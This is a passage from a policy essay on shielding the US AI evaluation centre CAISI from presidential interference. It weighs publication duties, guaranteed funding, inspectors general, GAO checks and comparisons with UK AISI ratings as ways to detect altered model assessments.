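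The duty to publish looks like the most worthwhile option. The House bill on CAISI would let the centre publish its evaluations, and Congress could instead require it to, with a deadline and an exception for details that would help attackers. A court could enforce the deadline, but it could not easily make the government write a good report. A 1990 law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. When the Bush administration missed its deadline, a federal court ordered it to produce the report, which came out in 2008. In April 2025, however, the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred authors working on the next one.

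A fixed timetable also makes interference easier to see. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, but the figures were already public. CAISI's assessments have no such timetable, so outsiders may not notice when one fails to appear.

Guaranteed funding gives an agency only limited protection, because its head can decline the money. The CFPB could draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress each year, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. An inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department, could look into claims that officials had changed a CAISI report. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the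 law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The Comptroller General, who runs GAO, is much harder to remove, because the term is 15 years and only Congress can end it early. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Comptroller General cannot carry out the law because Congress holds that removal power, so GAO could not block a model. But it could compare CAISI's findings with what the government published and tell Congress about any differences.

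The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a large majority before a commission acts. This would make hasty decisions harder, but a president could dismiss enough members to leave the commission unable to act. Companies then couldn't release any models if the law required the commission's approval first, but they could release all of them if the law allowed releases unless the commission objected.

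Gadinis would avoid presidential control by leaving standards and audits to private bodies. The worries about who pays those bodies would remain. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that allied governments would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They might not trust one the president controlled either.

### How to detect interference

CAISI could send GAO a sealed copy of every finished assessment before anyone in the White House or the company had commented on it. A year later, GAO could check how many had been published, how long publication had taken and what had changed. Removing instructions for an attack from the public version would be normal, but it would be alarming if risks rated "serious" were repeatedly downgraded to "moderate", or if the late reports were always about companies the president favours.

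Comparing CAISI's ratings with those of UK AISI, whose staff Trump can't dismiss, would provide another check. If both bodies privately rated the same ten models, and each was equally likely to give the milder rating on any model, CAISI would be milder on nine or more only about 1% of the time. Weaker tests at CAISI could also produce a gap that large, but they would not easily explain one that appeared only for companies on good terms with the White House.

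It would take a real case to settle whether Congress can stop a president from dismissing the director of a body that only tests and reports. Congress would have to create such a body and protect its director, and a president would have to dismiss the director anyway. Until the courts ruled, supporters could not count on that protection, so they would be wise to write the body's duty to publish into the same law.
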